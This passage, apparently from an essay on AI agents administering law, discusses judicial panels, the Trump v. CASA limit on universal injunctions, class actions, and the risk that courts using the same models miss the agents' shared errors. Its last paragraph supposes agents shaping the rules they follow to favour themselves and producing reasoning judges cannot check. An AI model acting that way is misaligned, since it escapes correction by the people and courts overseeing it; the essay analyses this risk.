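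A random draw would stop plaintiffs from choosing a sympathetic judge. The panel would also reduce the risk of an unusual ruling, though proportionally less if the unusual view were more common. If 10% of judges hold the view, the chance that it prevails falls from 10% with one randomly drawn judge to 2.8% with a majority vote of three. If 30% hold it, the chance falls only from 30% to about 22%. The panel's decision would apply to every agent, so any mistake would affect all of them.

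The Supreme Court has since limited what one judge can order. Several trial judges had blocked, for the whole country, President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. In *Trump v. CASA*, decided 6–3 on June 27, 2025, the Court held that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. A judge can give complete relief to the plaintiffs who have standing, but can't protect everyone else just because the government is probably acting illegally.

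Under that rule, a judge who found that a benefits agent had misread a statute would normally protect only the people who had sued. The agency could give its agents a list of those people and have them keep applying the old reading to everyone else. This is easier with software than with a large staff, who might forget who was on the list. The developer might prefer to make one change for everybody, but the judge couldn't usually require it. *CASA* therefore reduces the danger of one judge redirecting every agent, but it also makes it harder to correct a mistake that every agent shares.

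The Court left other ways to win broad relief. It did not decide whether judges can still cancel a federal agency's rule for everyone under administrative law. People can also sue together as a class, and within two weeks of *CASA* a judge in New Hampshire had blocked the citizenship order for a class of affected children. Class actions may suit disputes over AI agents. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue the company as a class over pay and promotion, largely because thousands of local managers had used their own discretion. If one model had applied the same reading of a rule to 1.5 million people, they would have a much stronger argument that a court could answer the question for all of them at once.

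The limit in *CASA* comes from the Court's reading of a statute, the Judiciary Act of 1789, so Congress could let a special panel issue wider orders about AI agents. The panel could apply its ruling to the parties first and delay the wider order until an appeals court had reviewed it. That would limit the harm from a bad ruling, but the agents' mistake would affect people outside the case for longer.

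### Courts that use AI themselves

All these remedies assume that the judge can see a mistake the agent missed. Noam Kolt questions this in *Superintelligence and Law*. Some American judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions, and in 2023 a Brazilian city used it to draft legislation. Kolt expects that a few leading models will underlie most legal work, which could create a "legal monoculture" in which agents that draft, interpret and enforce the law have the same blind spots.

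Courts could catch far fewer of an agent's errors if judges used the same model as the agent. Suppose an agent misreads a clause in 500 decisions, and all of them reach a court. If judges work independently and make the same mistake 10% of the time, they will miss 50 of the errors. If they instead adopt the model's answer in half of the cases, and the model repeats its mistake each time, they will miss 250 errors in those cases and 25 in the rest. The court would then uphold 275 of the 500 wrong decisions, and lawyers could cite those rulings as precedents.

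Judges don't simply accept software's output, and lawyers on the losing side will look for errors, though they may use the same models as the agent. A claimant who can't afford a lawyer may also ask an AI system whether an appeal is worthwhile. If that system has learned the same misreading as the agent that rejected her claim, she may conclude from its answer that the decision was correct and not appeal, so no judge will see the case.

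The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025 that cautions judges against delegating core judicial work, such as deciding cases, to AI. That October, two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help draft rulings that contained errors. Lawyers noticed the errors, some of which were invented quotations, but a plausible misreading of a statute would be much harder to spot.

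Courts could disclose which models they use and avoid the one whose conduct is in dispute. That would help with mistakes specific to one company's model, but less with mistakes that several companies' models share. Judges could also write down a provisional view before consulting any AI, which would preserve more of their independence but save less time. They would need enough practice at reading statutes without AI for that view to be useful.

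Kolt also considers what might happen if agents become much more capable than lawyers. An agent that helps to write or interpret the rules it must follow could make them more lenient towards itself. Agents might also produce legal reasoning that people can't follow, so a judge could approve an argument without being able to check it. Kolt calls the resulting loss of human influence "legal disempowerment". Kolt discusses using other advanced AI systems to check the agents, though the checkers may make the same mistakes. A person who loses such a case could still appeal, but the higher court might consult the same model.
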